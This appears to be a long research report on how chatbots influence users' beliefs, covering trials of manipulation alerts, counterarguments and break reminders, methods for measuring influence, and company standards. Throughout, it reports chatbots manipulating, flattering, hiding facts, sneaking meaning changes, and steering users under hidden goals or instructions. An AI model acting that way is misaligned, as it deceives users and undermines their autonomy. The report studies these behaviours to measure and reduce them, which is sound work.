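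The 150 participants planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used each of these patterns once per task. For example, the chatbot described one hotel as "a boutique gem" although the hotel cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. After each pattern, participants could follow or reject the chatbot's suggestion.

Two groups read a briefing about the patterns beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For two other groups, the dog barked during the conversation, named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

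| Protection | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that users could dismiss did reliably better than no protection. Half of the people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this alert. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alert requiring a written reply to protect people most. They suggest that writing may take attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people per group, the difference between the two kinds of alert could also be due to chance. So the study gives no reason to require a written reply, but it doesn't show that doing so backfires. The researchers also cite a trial with 373 participants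 in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

People hardly ever noticed the manipulation, even with the dog's help. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestions that came with it 77% of the time. The alerts that changed people's choices did not make them flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. This is the reverse of the label experiment, where perceptions changed and influence didn't. A survey that asks users whether a safeguard made them more aware could therefore overstate or understate how much it reduced the influence on them.

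The alerts were also frequent. The reported error rates imply about 13 over 28 replies for the group that could dismiss them, and nearly a third of those fell on replies that the researchers had intended to be harmless. Participants also made choices after harmless replies, but the results cover only choices made after manipulative ones. They therefore don't show whether people became more discerning or just more inclined to say no, even to a good hotel.

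Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that such a monitor adds a second layer of persuasion, because it changes what people choose without making them more aware of manipulation. It also has to read every message, and could learn which users are easiest to steer. People who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions and reported noticing less manipulation, although the researchers measured trust only afterwards. They recommend that outsiders audit the monitor and that it run on the user's own device, though the version they tested ran on their server.

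### Questions and counterarguments in place of answers

Instead of interrupting a reply, a designer can replace it with one that leaves more of the thinking to the user. OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that ChatGPT should do this for major personal decisions. For example, when a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT is supposed to ask questions and weigh pros and cons with them rather than give an answer.

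There is some evidence that questions help people reason. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logical arguments better when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it just explained or gave no feedback. Guided hints also produced the most learning in the earlier comparison of chatbot modes. But both studies used problems that had better and worse answers. We know much less about how questions affect someone deciding whether to leave a partner, or how users would respond if chatbots asked whether the conversation had changed how they see themselves, as researchers have proposed.

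Questions aren't neutral either, since each one directs the user's attention, as the items on the checklist did.

The evidence for counterarguments is stronger. Organisations have long appointed a "devil's advocate" to challenge whatever a group is inclined to believe. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role often struggle to argue well for a view they don't hold, and it is awkward to be the colleague who always disagrees. AI doesn't feel that awkwardness and may find it easier to argue for an assigned view. The paper cites a study by Chiang and colleagues, who gave groups an AI devil's advocate for risk predictions and found that it could improve decisions under the right conditions.

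Two AIs can also argue with each other while the user judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assess claims about the disease. Sometimes a single AI advised them, or two AIs argued opposite sides. With the debate, people judged claims more accurately, were talked out of correct answers less often, and had confidence that better matched their accuracy. People with mainstream views benefited most, while the debate made sceptics less overconfident. This study comes closest so far to testing the two-sided advice that the analysts and co-writers in the earlier experiments never got. A drawback is the time required, since each task took around 11 minutes.

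A counterargument needn't be so long. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a full conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons reduced it by 11.8. One paragraph below an ordinary reply might therefore provide most of the benefit, if it contains facts relevant to the user's reasons. A generic note about other points of view probably wouldn't do the same.

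This approach works best when someone knows which side the evidence supports. Costello and colleagues' AI argued that the theory was false, but if a developer chose the wrong side, the same method would presumably spread the developer's error. On a question such as whether to invite a sister to a party, an AI could only suggest how the sister might have felt. That may still be worth doing, because the sycophantic replies tended to leave out her point of view.

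Designers also shouldn't expect counterarguments to teach people to manage without them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI lowered people's belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. Users who get better answers with a devil's advocate may do no better than before once it is removed.

### Reminders to take a break

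ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. A pop-up headed "Just checking in" asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI describes the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time, but it published no trial results when it announced them. No published trial of any break reminder seems to have measured users' beliefs or self-image, so the evidence for these reminders is indirect.

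In the experiments, people's opinions and self-descriptions shifted within minutes, so a reminder that appears only after a long session would arrive too late. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that, of 404 regular users of AI companions surveyed, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. OpenAI doesn't say how long a session must be before the reminder appears, but if it takes an hour, most of these people would rarely see one.

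Breaks make more sense for conversations that last many hours, such as those in which users became delusional. Time away gives other people a chance to notice that something is wrong. But if the user returns to the same conversation, it still contains all the agreement that built up before the break. Suggesting a new conversation might be more useful, at least if the chatbot's memory doesn't carry the same beliefs over.

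Session limits would go further than reminders. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that a Drexel University team wants products for teenagers to include usage tracking, emotional check-ins and personalised limits. The team raises serious concerns, including lost sleep and falling grades. A limit could plausibly help a teenager who chats until three in the morning get some sleep, whether or not it affects their beliefs.

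It is less clear that limits would make people less lonely. In a trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, heavy users tended to be lonelier, according to MIT Media Lab. But this may be because lonely people chat more, in which case a limit would remove some company without addressing why they wanted it.

Even users who welcome reminders can be bothered by badly timed ones. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted 20 desk workers to take care of themselves. Eight of them complained that prompts arrived while they were concentrating, for instance during a presentation or minutes into an online meeting. They could skip a prompt, but the pet then looked sad, and one participant said this made a short delay feel like a penalty. Participants asked for a snooze button, quiet hours or a link to their calendar. A companion chatbot that expresses disappointment when its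 user leaves would create the same kind of pressure, but to keep chatting.

### What repetition does

Most of these experiments tested a protection in a single session, but a real product would show it for months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research that found people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears, and that changing its appearance slows this decline. The last column of the table is therefore mostly a forecast.

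| Protection | Evidence from trials | Burden on the user | Likely wear-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Weaken open political persuasion, with little effect on sycophancy or slanted autocomplete | A few seconds of reading | High, especially for a permanent banner |
| Prompts to reflect | Fewer wrong answers accepted in some trials, no benefit in others | High if they appear at every reply or require writing | High, since users can type anything to get past them |
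| Breaks | None on beliefs or self-image | Low, unless badly timed | High for reminders that one click removes, lower for fixed limits |

Counterarguments may stay effective longer than warnings, prompts to reflect or breaks, because their content changes with each question. A user who has learned to ignore a banner might still read a specific reason why their plan could fail. But users might also learn to skip the paragraph where such reasons appear, as people do with advertisements.

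Warnings lose their effect with repetition, which is a reason to interrupt users rarely. If a monitor flags nearly every second reply, users will probably start ignoring it within days. Raising its threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed manipulation, which may be a good trade if users still take notice of the remaining warnings. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, because missing a sales pitch for a hotel does less harm than missing encouragement to stop taking medication.

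### Who decides when to interrupt?

All these measures interfere with adults' use of a product they have chosen, and many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A critic could reasonably question a company's right to tell them to stop and think. This objection is strongest against session limits, which remove an option, and weakest against accurate labels, which only add information. The experiment on economic beliefs strengthens the objection, because a warning that makes people resist influence in general also makes them resist corrections they might have welcomed.

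The usual reply is to give users control. They could choose which monitor to install, set quiet hours, or decide in advance how late to chat on weeknights. A limit that people set for themselves is hard to call paternalistic, even if they later resent it. Giving users control also doesn't always weaken protection. In the meal experiment, one of the three forcing designs showed the AI's suggestion only when people clicked a button, and it did about as well as the designs that made them wait or answer first. But in the "I don't know" study, showing advice only on request did not help.

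If safeguards are left to users, those who don't feel influenced have no reason to turn them on, and people in these experiments were poor judges of whether they had been influenced. A company might therefore turn a safeguard on by default and make it easy to turn off. Users would keep the final say, and those who never open the settings would still get some protection. The default would itself be a deliberate influence, so the company should tell users about it and be able to show that it works, which nobody can yet do for break reminders.

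The objection also overlooks the other person in a quarrel, who has something to lose too. Protecting that person isn't paternalism toward the user, but it requires a safeguard that makes people more willing to repair a quarrel, and the warning labels did not do that.

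## How can developers measure their product's influence on users?

No published trial has measured whether break reminders protect users. Such a trial needs randomly assigned groups, a short questionnaire, and a way to reach the same people again a few weeks later.

Suppose a company that sells a writing assistant for letters to the council wants to know whether the assistant changes people's views on parking charges, and whether a new version with suggestions from both sides would change those views less. It should randomly assign people to write without the assistant, with the current default version or with the new one. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the assistant might already be less sure of their views, and the company couldn't tell whether a difference between the groups came from that or from the product.

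The company needs the no-AI group as well as the two versions. Conlon and Schwardmann needed such a group to find that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brings people's decisions closer together.

The result also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports Google DeepMind experiments in which 10,101 people learned about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and others read flip cards that leaned the same way. On policy, the conversations changed more minds than the cards did. On supplements, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. If the control group had read nothing, the same model might well have looked persuasive. A company should therefore give its control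 group whatever users would have had without the product, which may be only a blank page if the task is writing a letter to the council.

The location of a trial also matters. Results in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a UK trial is weak evidence about users in India.

### What to ask, and when

Participants should answer the same questions before the task, right after it and some weeks later. Asking beforehand makes the trial more precise, but it may also commit people to the view they state. The company could ask the first round of questions a few days before the task, mixed with unrelated ones, or skip that round for a random half of each group and check whether this changes the result.

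Developers can measure self-image with the trait distance used by Li and colleagues, and confidence with expected calibration error. The control group must also fill in every questionnaire, since people's ratings tend to converge when they give them twice. Developers can also measure willingness to do something that requires more commitment than a click. The DeepMind researchers asked participants whether they would sign a petition and whether they would give up part of their bonus for a campaign group. Akbulut and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be seeking personal advice from a friend, an acquaintance, an expert and a chatbot, which could show whether the chatbot is replacing other people as a source of advice.

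A question about whether the assistant seemed to favour a side should come last, so that it doesn't suggest the idea to people before they answer the other questions. The answers show whether users could have corrected for the influence themselves, but don't measure the influence.

Developers should choose one main measure in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, a questionnaire with 20 outcomes will produce one statistically significant result on average even if the product has no effect.

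### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of people per group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about what Jakesch and colleagues found with a heavily slanted assistant, requires about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

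This means that showing a product influences people takes far fewer participants than showing that a fix works. If the default version shifts opinions by 0.2 and the new version halves that shift, the two versions differ by only 0.1, and the company needs four times as many people to detect the difference as it needed to detect the original shift.

If people's answers to the first questionnaire correlate at 0.7 with their later answers, adjusting for the first answers roughly halves the required sample sizes, to about 200 and 800. If 15% of people drop out, the company has to recruit about 460 to end with 390.

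A result of "no significant difference" can easily mislead. With 390 people per group and no adjustment, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the true effect could still be 0.1 even if the measured difference is zero. The company should decide beforehand how much influence it would accept, then check whether the margin of error rules out anything larger.

### Why satisfaction scores mislead

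Most companies already compare versions of a product, but usually by how much people like each one. This could favour a version that changes users' self-image, if the change is part of what makes it pleasant to talk to.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The same was true of conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, often with signs of regret. These findings suggest that ratings can reveal influence that users regret while they are still in the chat, but miss influence that users never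 recognise.

### Testing whether users become more alike

The obvious test for homogenization is to measure the distance between every two users, before and after. But the pairs overlap, which is why Li and colleagues' result looked more certain than it was. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for this problem. It concerns pairs of AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to pairs of people:

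variance of the average = 4P/M + R/(number of pairs)

M is the number of people. P is the variance that each person contributes, since someone with unusual answers is far from everyone else, and R is the variance specific to each pair. The number of pairs grows so quickly that the second term soon becomes negligible, but the first term shrinks only as the number of people grows.

Li and colleagues' study had 46 people and 1,035 pairs. If P and R were both 1, the variance of the average would be about 0.088. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.003 and make the margin of error about five and a half times too narrow.

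The remedy is to resample people. A program draws 46 people at random from the original 46, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the average distance among them. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results give the margin of error. Someone drawn more than once has a distance of zero from their own copy, so the program leaves those pairs out. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes an alternative, the "vertex bootstrap", which replaces them with randomly chosen real pairs. In 300 simulations with no real association, the version that leaves the pairs out found a false association 3% of the time, below the 5% it allows.

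Developers can compare a group that used AI with a group that didn't by randomly shuffling people between the groups many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) used this method, shuffling whole essays. People helped by one language model wrote essays with more similar ideas than people without AI, while people helped by two models kept the normal variety of ideas. To test for change over time, a team would keep each person's two questionnaires together when shuffling.

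### What month-long trials have found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

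By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without AI, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Voice users ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same amount of time, but this advantage faded with heavier use. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended topics did. People who chatted longest did worse on all four measures, but they had chosen how long to chat.

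Two details of the analysis are worth avoiding. It compared people who chatted equally long, but the engaging voice itself had changed how long people chatted, with its users talking for 6.2 minutes a day and text users for 4.4. Adjusting for that time means the groups are no longer quite random, and it leaves out the effect of any extra time a design makes people spend, which a developer usually wants to count. The trial also measured its starting values for dependence and problematic use after the first week, so it could have missed an early increase.

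The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 UK adults recruited to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Using a method similar to persona vectors, the researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that covered warmth, humour, apparent emotion and talk about itself. They tested five strengths of this trait, with about 400 people at each. Half of the participants discussed emotional topics and the other half discussed policy. Separately, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

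Ordinary instructions would have been easier to use, but participants might have undone them by asking the chatbot to change its style. When simulated users did this, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models barely changed.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who used the warmer versions became more attached. They were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, a gap that widened over the month, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects peaked at moderate warmth and weakened at the strongest setting. A one-session test would have measured the warm chatbot's initial appeal but not how quickly it faded.

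Kirk and colleagues detected no benefit to emotional or social health. The margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way, which makes this result much more informative than most null results. The warmer versions also increased people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points. This effect did not appear in a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session. It looks like a clear case of unintended influence that takes weeks to develop, though people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

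It is less clear which part of the warmth was responsible. Some of the effects may come from the model agreeing with users, since its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as it was steered to be more relationship-seeking, across a slightly wider range than the trial used.

Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without AI for the month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows how to analyse a trial with a proper control group. It followed users of a wellbeing app and a control group for six weeks and tested whether their results diverged over time. The analysis kept everyone in their assigned group, however little they used the app. Otherwise, the app group would gradually shrink to the people who liked it.

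Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 37% replied, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. Statistical corrections help, but they can't show how the missing users were doing. By contrast, 87% of Kirk and colleagues' single-session participants returned after a month, so a follow-up within weeks is probably a better choice for most companies.

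### Scoring what the model writes

Trials take time and developers change their models often, but between trials they can at least score their chatbot's replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents eight statements for rating a chatbot's side of a conversation without needing a correct answer to compare it with. Three concern uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, three concern obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two concern excitement. A total of 877 people in three samples rated conversations, and those in the last two samples clearly distinguished deliberately sycophantic chatbots from more challenging ones.

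AI raters separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did, so developers could use them to score thousands of conversations cheaply. But the test used chatbots built to be very different, so it does not show that AI raters can detect the small differences between two releases of the same product.

A team should report the three parts separately. Raters trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, and a chatbot can be excited about a conversation while disagreeing with everything the user says. None of the eight statements covers whether the chatbot left out facts supporting the other side, and such omissions seem to affect people's opinions more than flattery does.

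Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, cover more kinds of behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to provoke six "dark patterns", including sycophancy, brand bias, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased or summarised. Three AI judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average across 14 models that are now old, from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. One judge, Gemini, was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini's replies. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Developers can test their own instructions, and should do so by running the prompts on the finished product.

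The DeepMind experiments show why scoring only a model's text can be a poor measure of its influence on users. On public policy, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30% of its replies, and one given only a hidden goal did so in 9%. A benchmark that counted tactics would have scored the two models very differently, but the experiments detected no difference in how often they changed people's views.

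### Simulated users

A language model playing the user may be a poor substitute for human participants. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with people in an earlier study, who saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best of the larger simulated users missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged how much reliance varied between subjects such as maths and law by 8.3 points, while assuming no variation would have been off by only 4.6. These were older open models, so newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to check that against real people before using them in place of participants.

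*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform and too positive in their feedback. The uniformity would be a particular problem when testing whether a product makes its users more alike. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so relying on simulated users could hide problems that affect some groups more than others.

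Developers can still use simulated users to see what a model *writes* in situations too dangerous for volunteers, such as a long conversation with a user who is becoming delusional.

### Reading real conversations without reading them

Companies also have records of what happens in their product. For the main part of their study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used *Clio* (2024), a tool that lets researchers study patterns in conversations without reading users' messages. A small model first discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion, then described what happened in them. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

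In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. For example, the chatbot could confirm that a user's relatives were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

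The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would fail only on severe cases. The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they rarely learned what users did next, and they could not know what the same users would have believed without Claude. If a user becomes a little more supportive of parking charges but never mentions it, the logs won't show the change. Logs are better for choosing where to run a trial, and these logs point to relationship advice.

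### Is it acceptable to test influence on people?

Measuring influence properly requires influencing people, sometimes in ways they wouldn't choose. Participants should at least know that they will talk to an AI and that researchers are studying how it affects them. Researchers often withhold the details because they expect that knowing them would change the results. This worry may be unnecessary for slanted autocomplete, where warning people made no difference, but warnings did make a difference for open political persuasion.

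Researchers who mislead participants owe them an explanation afterwards. The DeepMind researchers invented the investment funds, supplements and campaign groups in their study. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants finished with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. But an explanation may not undo the influence. Telling writers afterwards that their autocomplete had been biased did not reverse the shift in their opinions. Researchers should therefore repeat the main question after the explanation, and choose topics on which any remaining shift would do little harm.

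Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the team. Participants used it only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These results are only partly reassuring, because participants' enjoyment of the chatbot was a poor guide to whether it benefited them.

Companies experiment on ordinary customers whenever they release two versions and compare the ratings. Customers who click through terms of service have not given informed consent to a change in their self-image. Developers could reasonably limit tests on live users to changes expected to reduce influence, and test deliberately flattering or slanted versions only on paid volunteers.

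Influence is hardest to measure in children. Kirk and colleagues admitted only adults to their experiment, which protected children but means companies still have to guess how the same kind of product affects children. A defensible study would need a parent's permission, the child's own agreement and outside ethical review. It would involve no deception, and would compare the chatbot children already use with a version designed to be safer. Before the study, developers can test with simulated teenage users to catch replies that no child should see.

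### A test plan for a small team

The team behind the council-letter assistant could do the following in about six weeks.

1. Write down the main question, the largest acceptable influence and what would stop the release. For example, the team might hold the release if the new version shifts opinions on parking charges by more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with writing alone.

2. Run the old and new versions, with their real instructions, on 100 invented users. Half should favour the charges and half oppose them, and some should have their facts right. Check whether the assistant changes its facts to suit the user, whether it accepts good corrections and whether it keeps the writer's meaning. Two people should read a sample by hand.

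3. Try the new version on 30 paid volunteers and read every conversation, with their permission.

4. Recruit 1,380 adults and assign 460 each to no AI, the current default and the new version. Ask for their opinion and how sure they are before and after the letter, then whether they noticed a slant. Explain the study at the end. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, half an hour each costs about £8,300, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

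5. Ask the same questions three weeks later. Ten minutes each for the 85% or so who return adds about £2,300.

6. Compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, and report the margin of error along with the average. A trial of this size can show whether either version has a sizeable effect, but it may not show which of two similar versions is better. If that is the main question, the team should drop the no-AI group and put its participants into the other two.

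7. After release, repeat the second step whenever the model or its instructions change, and the trial when the scores move noticeably. A supplier's update to the underlying model counts as a change, even if the team hasn't touched its own code.

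## What do companies' own standards and the law require?

The council-letter team can use a trial to measure how far its assistant shifts people's opinions, but companies' published standards and the law only partly settle how much shift is allowed. They mostly concern influence that is intended or seriously harmful, and a small accidental shift in someone's views on parking charges is neither.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

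OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is a core part of a person's autonomy and identity.

A reply can emphasise one side without any agenda behind it, so the checklist that happened to put savings first and hopes last would probably not break this rule. The rule against sycophancy reaches further because it covers a reply's content regardless of motive. The facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A developer can test this by asking the same question several times with different opinions attached. When users want feedback on their work or ideas, the model should be a "firm sounding board"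 and offer constructive criticism.

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies, some of which show how hard it is to respond well. In one, a user who doesn't seem distressed writes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply says the user seems to have noticed a strong link, adds that such patterns may be coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. The question is good because it invites the kind of contrary evidence that players in the number puzzle never got. But the opening partly accepts the premise, the habit that *Lost in Delusion* singled out as harmful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

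Some of the rules are fixed, and others are defaults that developers and users can change. One fixed rule is that a model must not undermine someone's capacity or desire for human relationships. Objectivity and avoiding sycophancy are defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change these defaults, so they shouldn't drift during a conversation.

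The user may not see the instruction, though. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it answers no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but generally lets developers do this, subject to its rules against some forms of deception. Jakesch and colleagues did something similar when they gave a writing assistant a hidden opinion. OpenAI is stricter about its own products. It promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

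Under the Spec, models should also express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, by default in ordinary words instead of percentages. This fits the finding that people rely much less on answers that begin with "I'm not sure". In the income experiment, people's own confidence drifted toward the percentages they saw. Using words avoids those percentages, but nobody has shown that words have less of this effect.

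OpenAI calls the Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead, and not a claim that its models already comply. The GPT-4o update is the obvious example of a failure, since *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Spec already prohibited that kind of sycophancy. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe published tests that measure how well models follow the Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). However, the Spec describes only the model, and several of the best-documented effects on users come from product choices such as memory, custom instructions, where a summary sits on a page, and when autocomplete appears.

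### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe values the company tries to train into Claude. Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should also protect people's ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning ("epistemic autonomy") by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views.

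Part of the argument is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and Carlsmith say homogenization of views should be avoided. OpenAI's rules on agendas and sycophancy concern single conversations, but a developer would have to compare many users to detect homogenization.

The constitution's rule of thumb for recognising manipulation is that something is probably wrong if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This is a sensible test for deliberate influence, but it can't detect a shift that the model isn't trying to cause, such as users describing themselves as a little more cheerful after talking to a cheerful chatbot.

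Askell and Carlsmith apply a different standard to reliance. They consider it acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This standard does apply to unplanned effects, because it depends on what the user would think of the outcome. But it is hard to apply during a conversation, because the model would have to guess what the user would think.

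Even honest comfort involves choosing what to stress. Askell and Carlsmith imagine someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that grief reflects how much the person cared. Askell and Carlsmith allow this selective emphasis because the aim is compassion without deception, but the reply will still change how the person sees their own conduct, as intended.

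Google's published description of its Gemini app is much shorter than either document, but its default for contested subjects is similar. The app should present several points of view unless the user asks for one.

### How companies test political balance

Of these standards, political even-handedness is the one companies have tried hardest to measure. OpenAI explained its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The Decoder reports that the test used around 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded in ways that ranged from liberal to conservative. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rated each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the ratings covered five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing the model's own political opinion, covering the sides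 unequally, and refusing to answer without good reason.

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. The remaining bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts produced more of it than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed any political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and code, so that figure is a poor measure of how often political conversations are slanted.

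Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with pairs of prompts, such as a request to argue that the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better and the same request for the Republicans' approach. A model grades whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. In the results Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of pairs even-handedly, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since succeeded all of these.

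Paired prompts work well for revealing a double standard, such as a full essay for one party and three sentences for the other. But two equally one-sided essays would pass the test, and each user sees only one of them. Anthropic separately scored whether replies acknowledged opposing perspectives and found that only 28% of Sonnet 4.5's did, though someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want them. A company whose writing assistant offers unrequested suggestions would need to check each session on its own as well as compare sessions.

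The graders also don't fully agree on what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The biggest disagreement concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. The score therefore depends on whether a polite non-answer counts as neutral, which is partly a matter of opinion.

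### Is balance the right aim?

Asking users whether a model seems neutral is useful if a company's goal is trust, but it is a poor way to measure the model's influence, given how few people noticed the slant in the autocomplete experiments. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more.

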